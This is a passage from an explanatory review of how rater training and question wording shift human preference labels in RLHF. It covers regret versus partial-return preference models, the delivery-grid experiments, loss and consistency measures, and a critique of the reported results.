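# Effects of rater training and question wording on human preference labels

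## What is a preference label, and what is it assumed to express?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgments instead of a hand-written objective. Human raters compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a numerical reward to their comparisons, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that earn a high reward. A preference label records which of two outputs a rater chose. The outputs might be two chatbot replies or two short clips of a robot at work.

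Developers tend to treat a preference label as a measurement of what the rater wants. But the label also depends on how the rater turns her goals and her understanding of the task into a judgment of two particular outputs, and nobody observes that step. Two raters with identical goals may judge differently, and so may the same rater after she is taught a standard to apply or asked a narrower question than "which do you prefer?" We need some account of what a label is supposed to express before we can ask whether training and wording change labels, by how much, and whether those changes are desirable.

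### From comparisons to a reward function

Developers collect comparisons for practical reasons. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and that nobody can write a clear formula for good answers. The rater reads a conversation and two candidate replies, then marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work did not. In that work, as in other projects, the developers discarded the strength of each preference before training and kept only which reply won. The label is useful even if both replies are wrong.

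Lambert calls the design of the rating screen more of an art than a science, since few people have studied how small changes to it affect raters. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

The fitting program starts from some reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour or to each reply. For every pair in the data, it computes how probable the rater's choice would be if the rater cared about exactly those numbers, then adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices more probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log P(recorded choice) over all pairs. Where the rater marked a tie, each of the two choices counts for half. Researchers also use this loss to measure how well a set of labels agrees with a given formula.

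The data contain choices but no rewards, so the loss has no definite value until somebody supplies a formula for P, the probability of a choice given the rewards. This formula is called the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026) that anyone who designs an RLHF algorithm assumes a preference model, explicitly or not. They ran randomised experiments to see whether raters' choices could be brought closer to the model, whereas the usual response to a poor model is to look for a better one.

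Most preference models have the same outer shape. Give each segment (a short stretch of behaviour) a score, take the difference between the two scores, and put it through the logistic function:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two segments have equal scores, the rater picks either one with probability 0.5. The probability of picking the higher-scoring segment is about 0.73 when it leads by 1 and about 0.95 when it leads by 3. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule. It assumes that the rater usually picks the segment with the higher score but makes more mistakes when the scores are close. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant changes how consistent the rater is assumed to be, but not which segment scores higher. The preference models in dispute differ in how they define the score.

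### Three ways to score a segment

The common choice is partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Partial return does not depend on where the segment leaves the agent. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues objected to this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and introduced the regret preference model as an alternative. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the reward in the second, while the crash in the first has not happened yet. They suspect that their readers would prefer the second clip, and that seems right.

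Regret is the amount by which the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible decisions. To define it one needs two quantities from reinforcement learning. V*(s) is the total reward that an agent can expect from situation s onwards if it decides perfectly from then on. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a, and decides perfectly only after that. The gap between them is the price of choosing a. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other, and regret adds up the gaps:

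regret = sum over the steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Low regret is good, so the score that goes into the logistic function is minus the regret.

Change in expected return concerns outcomes where regret concerns decisions:

change in expected return = (partial return + V*(end)) − V*(start)

It is how much better or worse off the agent is after the segment, counting both the reward it has received and the reward it can still get.

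In a deterministic environment, where every action has one certain result, regret and change in expected return give the same labels. Q*(s, a) is then the reward for the step plus V* of the next situation. When this is substituted into the regret sum, every V* between the first and the last cancels, leaving V*(start) − partial return − V*(end). This is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The regret model uses negative regret as its score, so the two formulas give equal probabilities for every pair.

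Regret and change in expected return can predict different preferences when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that wins 9 or loses 10 with equal odds (a variant of a gamble that Knox and colleagues use in one of their proofs). The gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so taking it has a regret of 0.5, however it turns out. A rater then compares a clip in which the gamble wins with a clip of the safe choice. If she judges by regret, she should prefer the safe choice with a probability of about 0.62. If she judges by change in expected return, the winning clip leads by 9 points, and she should pick it almost every time. Similarly, a winning lottery ticket is a bad purchase with a good outcome. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either by the quality of the decision or by the outcome, and that training or the rating screen could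 influence which they use. The later experiments follow up on this idea.

### The delivery grid, and one pair worked through

Most of the evidence on steering raters towards these formulas comes from one delivery game that Knox and colleagues built for their 2022 study. A van moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, over a ten-by-ten map. It loses 1 on an ordinary road cell and 2 on a brick one. A roadblock adds a further loss of 1. A coin earns 1 and stays in place, so it can at best cancel the loss from an ordinary cell. The episode ends when the van reaches the destination, which earns 50, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. A van that drives into a house or off the map stays where it is and still takes the loss for the road.

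Raters learn all this as sums of money, and they drive the van on practice maps before they judge anything. The designers wanted people to spot bad driving easily but struggle to work out the best route from most cells. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes raters can tell a best route from a slightly worse one.

Suppose the van is on ordinary road and the goal is three cells east and three cells north, six moves away. There are coins on the cells directly west, southwest and south of the van. In segment A the van drives three cells east. It finds no coins, pays 3, and ends three moves from the goal. In segment B it drives west, south and east, picks up a coin on each move, breaks even, and ends one cell south of where it started, seven moves from the goal.

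If each move gives a reward of −1 and the prize gives 50, the start is worth 44, the end of A is worth 47 and the end of B is worth 43. The regret of A is therefore 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0, and the regret of B is 44 − (0 + 43) = 1.

| Score | Segment A | Segment B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −1 | 0.73 |

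(If the last move earned the 50 without the usual charge of 1, all three values would rise by 1 and the table would stay as it is. The position of the coins does matter. Since coins stay put, a coin on a short route to the goal makes the cells around it worth more, and with some layouts the regret of B would shrink to zero.)

So a rater who understands the game perfectly and wants the van to make as much money as possible could defend either label. If she compares how much money the vans make on screen, she chooses B with probability 0.95. If she compares how well they are driven, she leans towards A, but less strongly, because B wasted only the equivalent of one move.

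Suppose she picks A and the fitting program assumes partial return. Under the true rewards, that choice had a probability of 0.05. The program has no access to the true rewards, so it can lower its loss only by changing its estimates of them. It might estimate that a coin is worth less than 1, or that being nearer the goal is a reward in itself. The estimate of what she values then also reflects what she expects to happen later.

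Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm this does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed an environment in which it leads to the worst possible result. To reach a big prize, the agent has to pass through an intermediate stage where it loses 1 unit of reward, and after each prize it faces a long wait before it can try again. Raters who look ahead favour clips that end at the intermediate stage, because the prize is near. If the program assumes partial return when it fits a reward to unlimited comparisons of single steps, the reward it learns for each situation is the value of that situation, up to a constant. An agent trained on that reward settles at the intermediate stage and loses 1 unit of true reward per step forever.

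Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, had reached a milder conclusion. They argue that when raters follow regret but the program assumes partial return, it learns roughly the negative of each action's regret, and an agent that maximises this quantity still behaves optimally if the estimate is exact. Errors in the estimate can make the agent behave worse, mainly by giving it an arbitrary incentive to end the episode or avoid ending it. The two conclusions seem to differ partly because Knox and colleagues fit a number to each action in each situation, which can penalise the agent for staying put when it should move on. This penalty isn't possible in Marklund and colleagues' method, which fits numbers only to situations.

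In a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, untrained people's choices fit regret better than partial return. The study collected 1,812 labels from 50 raters on the delivery grid, after removing people who had misunderstood the game. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, where random guessing would score 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the values of the start and end positions were still associated with raters' choices. Because the grid was deterministic, the result is equally good evidence for change in expected return. The fit was modest in absolute terms, with the regret model giving the raters' choices a typical probability of about 0.57, against 0.54 for partial return. Some of the poor fit must be noise on pairs that were nearly equal, but these raters were still not following any of the formulas closely, which leaves room for others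 to influence their choices.

### Goals, understanding and expression

A rater's label can change because her goals have changed, because her understanding of the task has changed, or because she now uses a different process to choose, even though her goals and understanding are the same. Someone who sees only the labels can't tell which of these happened.

A preference label can depend on a person's goals. Marklund and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that observes only her choice cannot tell which. More vegetable dishes would help in the first case, and a healthier ice cream in the second. If Alice stopped caring about her health, her label might flip, which would reflect a real change in what she wants.

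The effect of a rater's understanding on her label is harder to spot. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. One clip shows a single step to the left edge, and the other shows a longer move towards the treasure. A rater who believes that the left edge is a dead end picks the longer move, while one who believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right picks the step to the left. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, so correcting the mistaken rater would change her label but not her goals.

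Marklund and Van Roy use the example to criticize the regret model. To recover goals from regret, the algorithm has to assume that the rater knows the environment and the best way to act in it. If the algorithm has the correct map and assumes the rater has it too, it treats her mistaken choice as evidence of a large reward on the left. They propose bootstrapped return instead, which adds the value the rater believes the end position has, correctly or not, to the partial return. They prove that, under certain axioms, this allows goals to be recovered even from raters with wrong beliefs. Change in expected return is similar but uses the true values instead of the believed ones. Their criticism of the regret model matters wherever people judge work they could not do themselves, and doing such work is one of the main reasons for building AI systems.

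The remaining factor is expression, or how raters use what they know and want to choose a label. For example, a van's owner who knows the game and wants the money may either add up the coins or judge the driving. Training and rewording aim to change expression. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say explicitly that they do not try to alter the rater's reward function, only how people use it when they choose. This claim is fairly easy to defend in their experiments, because they assigned the goal themselves (maximise the score), taught every group the same rules, and afterwards quizzed the raters and discarded data from those who had not understood.

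This distinction is harder to defend outside such a set-up. Nobody assigns a goal to a person who compares two essays or two pieces of medical advice, so nobody can check afterwards that the goal stayed the same. Even on the grid, understanding and expression are not entirely separate. Someone who learns to calculate regret has to think about best routes, and she may come away knowing the game better than the control group does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise a similar concern, that their interventions merely taught people more about the rewards, and reject it based on their full results.

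### Single replies and longer interactions

The choice among these three formulas does not matter for the most common kind of chatbot label, in which a rater compares two replies to the same prompt. Each segment is one step long, and both start from the same place, so V*(start) cancels. If the exchange ends with the reply, no further reward follows, so V*(end) is zero. Every formula then reduces to the reward for the reply itself, and all three give the same probabilities.

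Knox and colleagues (2023) extend the point to the training algorithm, including cases where the conversation continues. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT fitted a number to each reply and trained the model to produce the reply with the highest number, ignoring later turns. That number can be interpreted as minus the regret, which already includes the later consequences, so ignoring later turns is correct. The code is the same if the number is interpreted as a reward, but then ignoring later turns is an odd decision that nobody has explained. Knox and colleagues favour the regret interpretation because it needs fewer unexplained assumptions.

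A rater may choose a different reply when she takes the rest of the conversation into account. Suppose a user describes a problem vaguely, and one reply guesses what he means and gives a full answer while the other asks him a question. The guess may well be more useful if she judges each reply alone, but she may prefer the question if she considers how the conversation would continue. According to Lambert, developers normally collect a label only on the last turn of a conversation. Some collect one at every turn, continue from the chosen reply, and then commonly treat each turn as a separate prompt in training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in the 2026 revision of their paper that, to their knowledge, few training pipelines yet used preferences over multi-turn interactions, and that they expected their methods to be most useful for language models that act over longer stretches.

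For single replies, then, raters disagree mostly about the reward itself, such as how much a factual error should count against a pleasant tone or whether a longer answer is better. None of the three formulas describes these disagreements.

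## How is a shift in preference labels measured?

Researchers measure a shift in preference labels by assigning raters to groups at random and comparing the groups' labels, because they can't observe how the same people would have labelled without the training. If raters trained to judge by regret produce labels that fit the regret model well, that alone is little evidence that the training changed their labels, because untrained raters' labels on the delivery grid already fit the regret model better than the partial return model.

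Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured shifts in preference labels in five experiments, each with a control group they did not try to influence. In one experiment, raters saw each segment's partial return or regret on screen while they chose. In another, the researchers taught raters to calculate one of these scores and choose by it, and a follow-up tested raters trained this way in a different game. The other two experiments changed only the question above the segments, first on the usual grid and then on one with tunnels that send the van to a random place.

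It also matters which pairs the groups label. In four of the experiments every group labelled the same pairs, so difficulty did not differ between groups. In the on-screen experiment each rater had her own set of pairs, and the mix differed between groups. Pairs from a second round of collection, where one clip ends the game early and the other does not, made up 46% of the partial return group's pairs and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. These pairs are probably easier, since it is easy to notice when a van reaches the prize. If so, the steered groups would have looked somewhat more consistent even if the numbers on screen had no effect.

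Finally, researchers need to measure how well the labels fit the rival model as well as the target model. If raters have moved from regret to partial return, their labels should fit the partial return model better and the regret model worse. If the labels fit both models better, the raters may only have become more careful.

### Cross-entropy loss and the scaling constant

Averaged over N pairs, the cross-entropy loss is

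loss = −(1/N) × sum over pairs of [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the label: 1 and 0 for segment 1, 0 and 1 for segment 2, and 0.5 each for no preference. In the coin example, where the van in segment A drives towards the goal and the van in segment B collects three coins, the possible labels have these losses:

| Label | Loss under partial return | Loss under regret |
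|---|---|---|
| A | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| No preference | 1.55 | 0.81 |

If training makes a rater switch from A to B, the loss on her label falls by 3 under partial return and rises by 1 under regret, because B leads A by 3 under the first model and trails it by 1 under the second. For any pair, switching the label changes the loss by the size of the lead, so pairs with large leads affect the loss most. A van that collects the prize can lead by 50 points in partial return, and a single label against it would add about as much loss as 72 labels on tied pairs.

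These figures assume that raters make errors at the rate implied by a coin being worth exactly 1, but there is no reason to expect that rate because the scale of the game's rewards is arbitrary. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards by a constant, trying 25 values for each set of labels and each model and keeping the one with the lowest loss. A larger constant implies more consistent raters.

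The authors say their constants run from about −1 to 1, but their formula for the 12 positive values starts at 0.01, grows by a factor of 1.236 each time, and ends near 0.10. This may just be a misprint. If the list really stopped at 0.10, very consistent groups would have needed a larger constant than any available, and the reported losses would understate how well they fit. The comparisons do not seem to depend on the choice of constant, since the authors report the same ranking of the groups at every positive value they tried.

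They also fit the constant to the same labels they score, whereas Knox and colleagues fitted it on nine tenths of their labels and scored the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth they held out. I doubt this matters much, because choosing one number from a list of 25 is unlikely to overfit several hundred labels.

A more serious problem is that fitting the constant does not cancel out differences in rater consistency. If every pair has the same lead and raters choose the higher-scoring segment 70% of the time, the best constant gives a predicted probability of 0.7 and a loss of 0.61. If another group applies the same standard but chooses the higher-scoring segment 90% of the time, its loss is 0.33, a little over half as large.

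### Noiseless accuracy and ties

Noiseless accuracy is the share of labels that match the choice a preference model would make without randomness. It needs no scaling constant, and it counts every mismatch as one error, even when the rater chose an option that trails by 50 points. In the coin example, label B is correct under partial return and wrong under regret.

Ties complicate the accuracy test. If two clips each show three moves on ordinary road, without coins or obstacles, both have a partial return of −3, and the noiseless model doesn't predict which one a rater will prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain how they score such pairs, or what they do when a rater has no preference. In the on-screen experiment, the control group's accuracy under partial return was 48.6%, slightly worse than chance. Counting ties as errors could produce this result, but so could the choice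 of pairs, some of which the researchers picked to bring out the differences between the models.

Ties could also distort the comparison between groups. The practice pairs for the trained raters included some with equal partial returns, so raters in the partial return group could have learned that "no preference" was the right label there. If the accuracy test counts that label as correct on a tie, some of the group's gain may come from a change in how its raters use "no preference". The cross-entropy loss avoids this problem because every label has a loss of 0.69 when two segments have equal scores.

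### Pairs on which the models disagree

Many pairs contain almost no information about which standard a rater uses. For example, if one van hits a sheep and the other doesn't, both models predict the same choice. The labels for such pairs could not vary in these experiments, because the researchers removed anyone who ever preferred the van that hit the sheep.

Knox and colleagues show which pairs are informative by splitting a segment's score under regret into two parts. On a deterministic grid, the lead of segment 1 over segment 2 under regret is

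D_R + D_V

where D_R is the difference in partial return and D_V is the difference in the change of state value, V*(end) − V*(start). The partial return model uses only D_R. The models therefore predict opposite choices when D_V has the opposite sign to D_R and is larger. For A against B in the coin example, D_R is −3 and D_V is 4.

The share of pairs on which the models disagree limits how large a shift can look. Suppose that the models disagree on 20% of pairs and there are no ties. Raters who follow regret perfectly will then have an accuracy of 80% under partial return. If training makes them follow partial return perfectly, their accuracy rises to 100%, a gain of only 20 points. On the disagreement pairs alone, it would rise from 0% to 100%.

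In the training and question experiments on the ordinary grid, 428 of the 500 pairs consisted of clips with three random moves, so the researchers did not select those pairs for disagreement between the models. They plotted all the labels by D_V and D_R, shaded the region where the models disagree, and looked at where raters switched from one choice to the other. This boundary lies along the line D_R = 0 for raters who follow partial return, and along the diagonal D_R + D_V = 0 for raters who follow regret. A reader of the plots has to judge the boundary by eye.

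### Estimating the standard with a regression

A more formal test is to hold the difference in partial return fixed, as Knox and colleagues did with their untrained raters. At differences of −1 and −2, they found rank correlations of at least 0.3 between state value and choice. A logistic regression extends this idea to all pairs at once:

log-odds of choosing segment 1 = b₁ × D_R + b₂ × D_V

Equal positive weights mean that raters follow regret, and a zero weight on D_V means that they follow partial return. Most real groups will probably fall somewhere in between. To measure a shift, we add a variable G that is 0 for the control group and 1 for the trained group:

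log-odds = b₁ × D_R + b₂ × D_V + G × (c₁ × D_R + c₂ × D_V)

The interaction c₂ is the change in the weight on state value. It isn't enough on its own to show a shift in what raters follow, because raters who only become more consistent will have larger weights on both variables. If the weights go from 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.4, then c₂ is 0.2, but the raters are still following regret. If they go from 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1, the raters have moved most of the way to partial return. The comparison should therefore use the ratio of the two weights, which is b₂/b₁ in the control group and (b₂ + c₂)/(b₁ + c₁) in the trained group.

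The coin example shows how individual pairs help determine this ratio. If the ratio is w, A's lead is proportional to −3 + 4w, so a rater leans towards A if w is above 0.75 and towards B if it is below. Every disagreement pair has such a threshold between 0 and 1, and a good set of pairs has thresholds spread over the whole range.

On the grid with tunnels, D_R + D_V is still the lead in change in expected return, but it is no longer the lead under regret. The regression then needs a third variable for luck, which is how much better each van's moves turned out than they would on average. Raters who follow change in expected return give luck no separate weight, while raters who follow regret subtract it in full. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have published their labels, so others can run these regressions if they account for each rater having contributed about 50 labels.

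### Did the raters only learn the game better?

The trained raters may also have understood the game better than the control group did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that this effect may be mixed with the other effects of training, but they expect it to be small because every rater had passed a comprehension test, and because a group that only understood the rewards better should have the lowest loss under *both* models. They say no group did.

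The test was fairly easy. Raters in the training and question experiments needed 3.5 points out of 6 to pass. The questions covered the goal of the game, what happens when the van meets a house, a sheep or a roadblock, and whether roadblocks and brick roads are ever worth taking. They didn't cover how much a coin is worth or which route is best, so people with quite different levels of understanding could pass.

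The exclusions in the main training experiment are more worrying. The researchers removed 9 of 19 raters from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group for poor comprehension or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Chance could produce a gap this large, though not often. Learning to calculate regret may have taught people the game, as the objection claims. The exclusions also weaken the random assignment, because they leave nearly all of the regret group to be compared with only the more attentive and knowledgeable half of the control group. This could make the effect of regret training look smaller than it was.

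The argument from losses holds up better for partial return than for regret. The authors' plots put the groups in the following order relative to the control group, though some of the differences are tiny:

| Experiment | Target model | Loss under target | Loss under rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Partial return | Lower | Higher |
| Training, same game | Regret | Lower | Lower |
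| Training, new game | Partial return | Lower | Higher |
| Training, new game | Regret | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Question, usual grid | Partial return | Lower | Higher |
| Question, usual grid | Regret | Lower | Lower |
| Question, tunnels | Regret | Lower | Lower |
| Question, tunnels | Change in expected return | Lower | Lower |

(The rival is the other model that the experiment tested. The ordering under the rival model is least clear for regret training in the same game.)

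Whenever the target was partial return, the labels came to fit partial return better and regret worse. Better understanding cannot easily explain this, because it should not make people worse at recognising good driving. In the training experiments, both the partial return group and the control raters had learned what the "score so far" was, so the groups did not differ in that knowledge.

When the target was regret, the two losses usually rose or fell together. We would expect both to fall if raters understood better, but also if raters who already leaned towards regret now applied it more consistently. The two models agree on many pairs, so greater consistency under one tends to improve the fit of the other.

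In the tunnel experiment, the question aimed at change in expected return produced the lowest loss under both models. The authors had said this pattern would indicate better understanding, but their reply draws on the three original experiments and does not address this result. Asking raters a different question does not teach them what a coin is worth, so the pattern can arise without any extra learning. The authors' test therefore can't show whether understanding improved.

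A cleaner design would teach every group both scores and randomise only which one they should use. The on-screen experiment came close, because all its groups saw partial return and regret during practice and only the display during labelling differed. However, that display also gave raters information about each pair that they would otherwise have had to work out.

### Agreement between raters and with oneself

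Researchers who label text usually have no known reward function, so they cannot calculate the loss under a true score. They often report how much raters agree instead. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

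In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people label each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies to study how raters reach their choices. Agreement between the raters had an alpha of 0.25, which means that two raters agree on roughly 62% of pairs if raters pick both options equally often. The new labels matched those in the original dataset 59% of the time. The text was blurred until raters moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could track their reading. Raters who agreed were more likely to have reread something, while raters who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two replies. These records might help distinguish undecided raters from careless ones, but so far the findings are only correlations.

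Raters can agree closely without following the intended standard. If one group judges entirely by regret and another entirely by partial return, each can have an alpha near 1 while contradicting the other on every pair where the two measures disagree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could not have used an agreement coefficient within their groups because no two raters in a group labelled the same pair, apart from one attention check.

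Repeated items measure how consistently a rater agrees with herself. If she chooses her favoured option with probability p each time, independently, she gives the same label twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 for p = 0.7 and 0.82 for p = 0.9. Repeats would therefore reveal, without a preference model, the gain in consistency that nearly halved the loss in the earlier example. Reworded items test whether a rater's judgment stays the same when the phrasing changes but the meaning doesn't.

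Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use both checks in *Position*, which argues that many labels do not express a real preference. They studied existing ratings of chatbot replies and of how harmful various requests were, mostly on 100-point scales. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

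Large differences in individual ratings don't always mean that the wording had an effect. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, which looks much more like a real effect. Separating the effect of wording from ordinary fluctuation would also require repeat ratings with identical wording, which the harm ratings didn't include.

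In their headline results, Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out raters who seem inconsistent flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. Their detailed analysis supports a smaller shift in the mean. They split the raters at the median of an inconsistency measure, and the more consistent half rated content 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

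The researchers counted flips in a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a rating of 50 as the boundary between harmful and harmless. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 prompts changed category when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure would fit either 17 flips among about 91 prompts or all 28 flips among about 150. If there were about 150 prompts, filtering out the less consistent raters would flip only about 11% of them.

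The measure can also count careful judgment as inconsistency. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance among equally many of her ratings drawn at random. Someone who gives 20 to a mild privacy question and 80 to a serious one may be judging carefully, but the difference raises her variance within the theme. Someone who gives 95 to everything in the theme looks very consistent. This could explain part of the correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean harm rating. The filter may therefore remove raters who are lenient, or who distinguish mild questions from serious ones, along with unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the labels.

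Consistency checks cannot detect a rater who has a stable but unintended reading of the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat, as will a rater on the delivery grid who always counts coins when the researchers want her to judge the driving. Repeats can therefore supplement a comparison with the target model but can't replace it. They add little work for raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from each rater to estimate her consistency reliably. In a session of 50 pairs, 8% is only four repeats, so a study of that size could estimate consistency for the whole group but not for each rater.

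## Can raters be trained to follow a chosen preference model?

The easiest way to make raters follow a formula is to do the calculation for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this first to find out whether raters' choices would change at all, before trying to change them by teaching. The method is impossible in a real project because the calculation needs the reward function that the project is meant to learn.

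### Numbers on the screen

Raters in all three groups first drove the van around practice maps while the screen showed four figures. The "score" was the partial return. The "best possible score from start" was the most money the van could have made from its first cell, and the "best possible score given your moves" was the most it could make in total, given the route it had already taken. The "opportunity cost" was the difference between those two, which is the regret. The researchers explained it as the least money the van loses by taking this route instead of the best one.

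The groups were treated the same until they began labelling. One group of 39 raters then saw the van's score and its components beside each clip. Another 43 saw the two best possible scores and the opportunity cost, and the 42 in the control group saw only the clips. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told the raters to use the figures.

Many raters evidently followed the chosen preference model. In the group that saw scores, 75.3% of labels matched the noiseless partial return model, compared with 48.6% in the control group. In the group that saw opportunity costs, 75.8% of labels matched the regret model, compared with 55.9% in the control group.

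The groups labelled different pairs, though, and the two steered groups had many more pairs in which one van finishes early. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the control raters were right about every such pair. These pairs were 21% of their total, so to average 48.6% under partial return they must have been right about only 35% of the rest. If they had labelled the partial return group's mix, in which 46% were such pairs, they would have averaged about 65%. The same calculation for regret raises the control group from 55.9% to about 67%. Even on this extreme assumption, the mix of pairs leaves 9 or 10 points of the gap between the steered and control groups unexplained for each model, and milder assumptions leave more.

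The control raters may also have come from an earlier dataset, which Knox and colleagues published in 2022. The figures of 39, 43 and 42 cover the first round of collection, and the appendix lists another 25, 22 and 8 raters for the second. If the second-round raters were new people, the control group had 50 raters in all, the same number as in the 2022 dataset, and contributed a similar number of labels. Neither paper says that the two sets are the same. If they are, the researchers recruited the control group before the others instead of assigning people to all three groups at random.

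With those reservations, the experiment shows that raters respond to a standard when they are shown it. This isn't very surprising, because a figure that the employer prints next to each clip is a strong hint about what the employer wants, even without an instruction. The harder question is whether raters can apply a standard that they have to work out themselves.

### How the training worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then built a course that a real project could use, since it needs no reward figures on the screen during the actual labelling. They avoided all technical terms. Partial return became the "score so far". The most the van could still earn from the cell where the clip ends became the "biggest possible score increase", and the sum of the two became the "biggest possible final score". The course went like this:

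1. Raters learn the rules of the delivery game and drive the van on practice maps, with the relevant figures on the screen.
2. They learn to calculate the figures. The partial return group works out the score so far for three clips. The regret group works out the biggest possible score increase for three clips and the biggest possible final score for three more. Both groups get feedback on their answers.
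3. They label six pairs with no guidance.
4. The researchers give them the rule, which is that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far (or the higher biggest possible final score), and take them through a detailed example.
5. They label six more pairs. After each one the screen shows whether the label was correct and explains why, even if it was.
6. They read a warning against the rival standard. The partial return group learns not to pick a van because it looks likely to earn more later, and the regret group learns not to pick a van merely because its score so far is higher. Six more pairs with feedback follow.
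7. They drive on the map that the researchers had kept back for the real task, and then label 50 pairs from it without any feedback.

Both groups practised on the same pairs. In some pairs, one van had the higher score so far but also the higher regret, so the correct label differed between the groups.

The regret group never learned to calculate regret in full. Both clips in a pair began in the same cell, so they had the same starting value and raters could ignore it. In the coin example, the highest possible final score is 44 for the van that drives towards the goal and 43 for the van that collects the coins. The difference of 1 equals the difference in regret.

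The control group learned the game and the meaning of the score so far, but wasn't taught a rule or given practice in applying one. The course was fairly short. The $7.50 fee, which the researchers set to pay $15 an hour at the median pace, implies a session of about half an hour. People who were not taught a preference model took about half as long.

### Results in the same game

Each group ended up with ten raters. After partial return training, 75.5% of labels matched the partial return model, compared with 53.7% in the control group. After regret training, 75.4% matched the regret model, compared with 68.8% in the control group. In a session of 50 pairs, that is about eleven more matching labels per rater for partial return and about three more for regret.

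The plots of the labels support the same conclusion. Partial return training made raters largely ignore the value of the van's final position, which influenced them much less than it did the other groups. Their choices switched from one clip to the other roughly where the difference in score changed sign. This is the more impressive of the two results, because untrained people consider the final position without being told to, and these raters had to suppress that tendency.

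The smaller gain for regret probably reflects how close untrained raters already were. The design of the pairs may have brought them closer still. When Knox and colleagues fitted a separate weight to each part of the regret formula in their 2022 data, the reward within the clip and the value of the end position came out almost equal, as the formula requires, but the value of the start position got only about half the weight it should have. So people seem to judge where a van has got to better than they allow for where it began. With a shared starting cell this mistake can't affect the label. In the on-screen experiment the vans often began in different cells, and the control group there matched regret on only 55.9% of pairs. The display of opportunity costs may have helped partly by correcting an error that nobody in the training experiment had the chance to make. (The pairs differed in other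 ways too, so this is only a guess.)

Trained raters also answered "can't tell" less often, because they had a rule to apply. Out of 500 pairs, the researchers discarded 27 such answers from the control group, 9 from the regret group and 3 from the partial return group.

Labels from the partial return group agreed with the rule only 75.5% of the time, which is odd because the rule is a simple sum. In the last six practice pairs, every rater in this group agreed with the rule equally often, most likely because they all got every pair right. We would not expect the same people to break the rule on a quarter of the pairs a few minutes later. Ties are a more likely cause, since two clips of three random moves will often have the same score. If a fifth of the pairs were ties and each counted as an error, a rater who never broke the rule would score 80%. The training may therefore have worked better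 than 75.5% suggests.

Practice scores did vary in the regret group, and the researchers checked whether raters who had followed the rule more closely in practice also did so in the real task. The correlation was −0.14. With ten raters, this is compatible with almost any true relationship, but it doesn't support using a short practice test to pick out the raters who have learned the standard.

### Training and wording changed together

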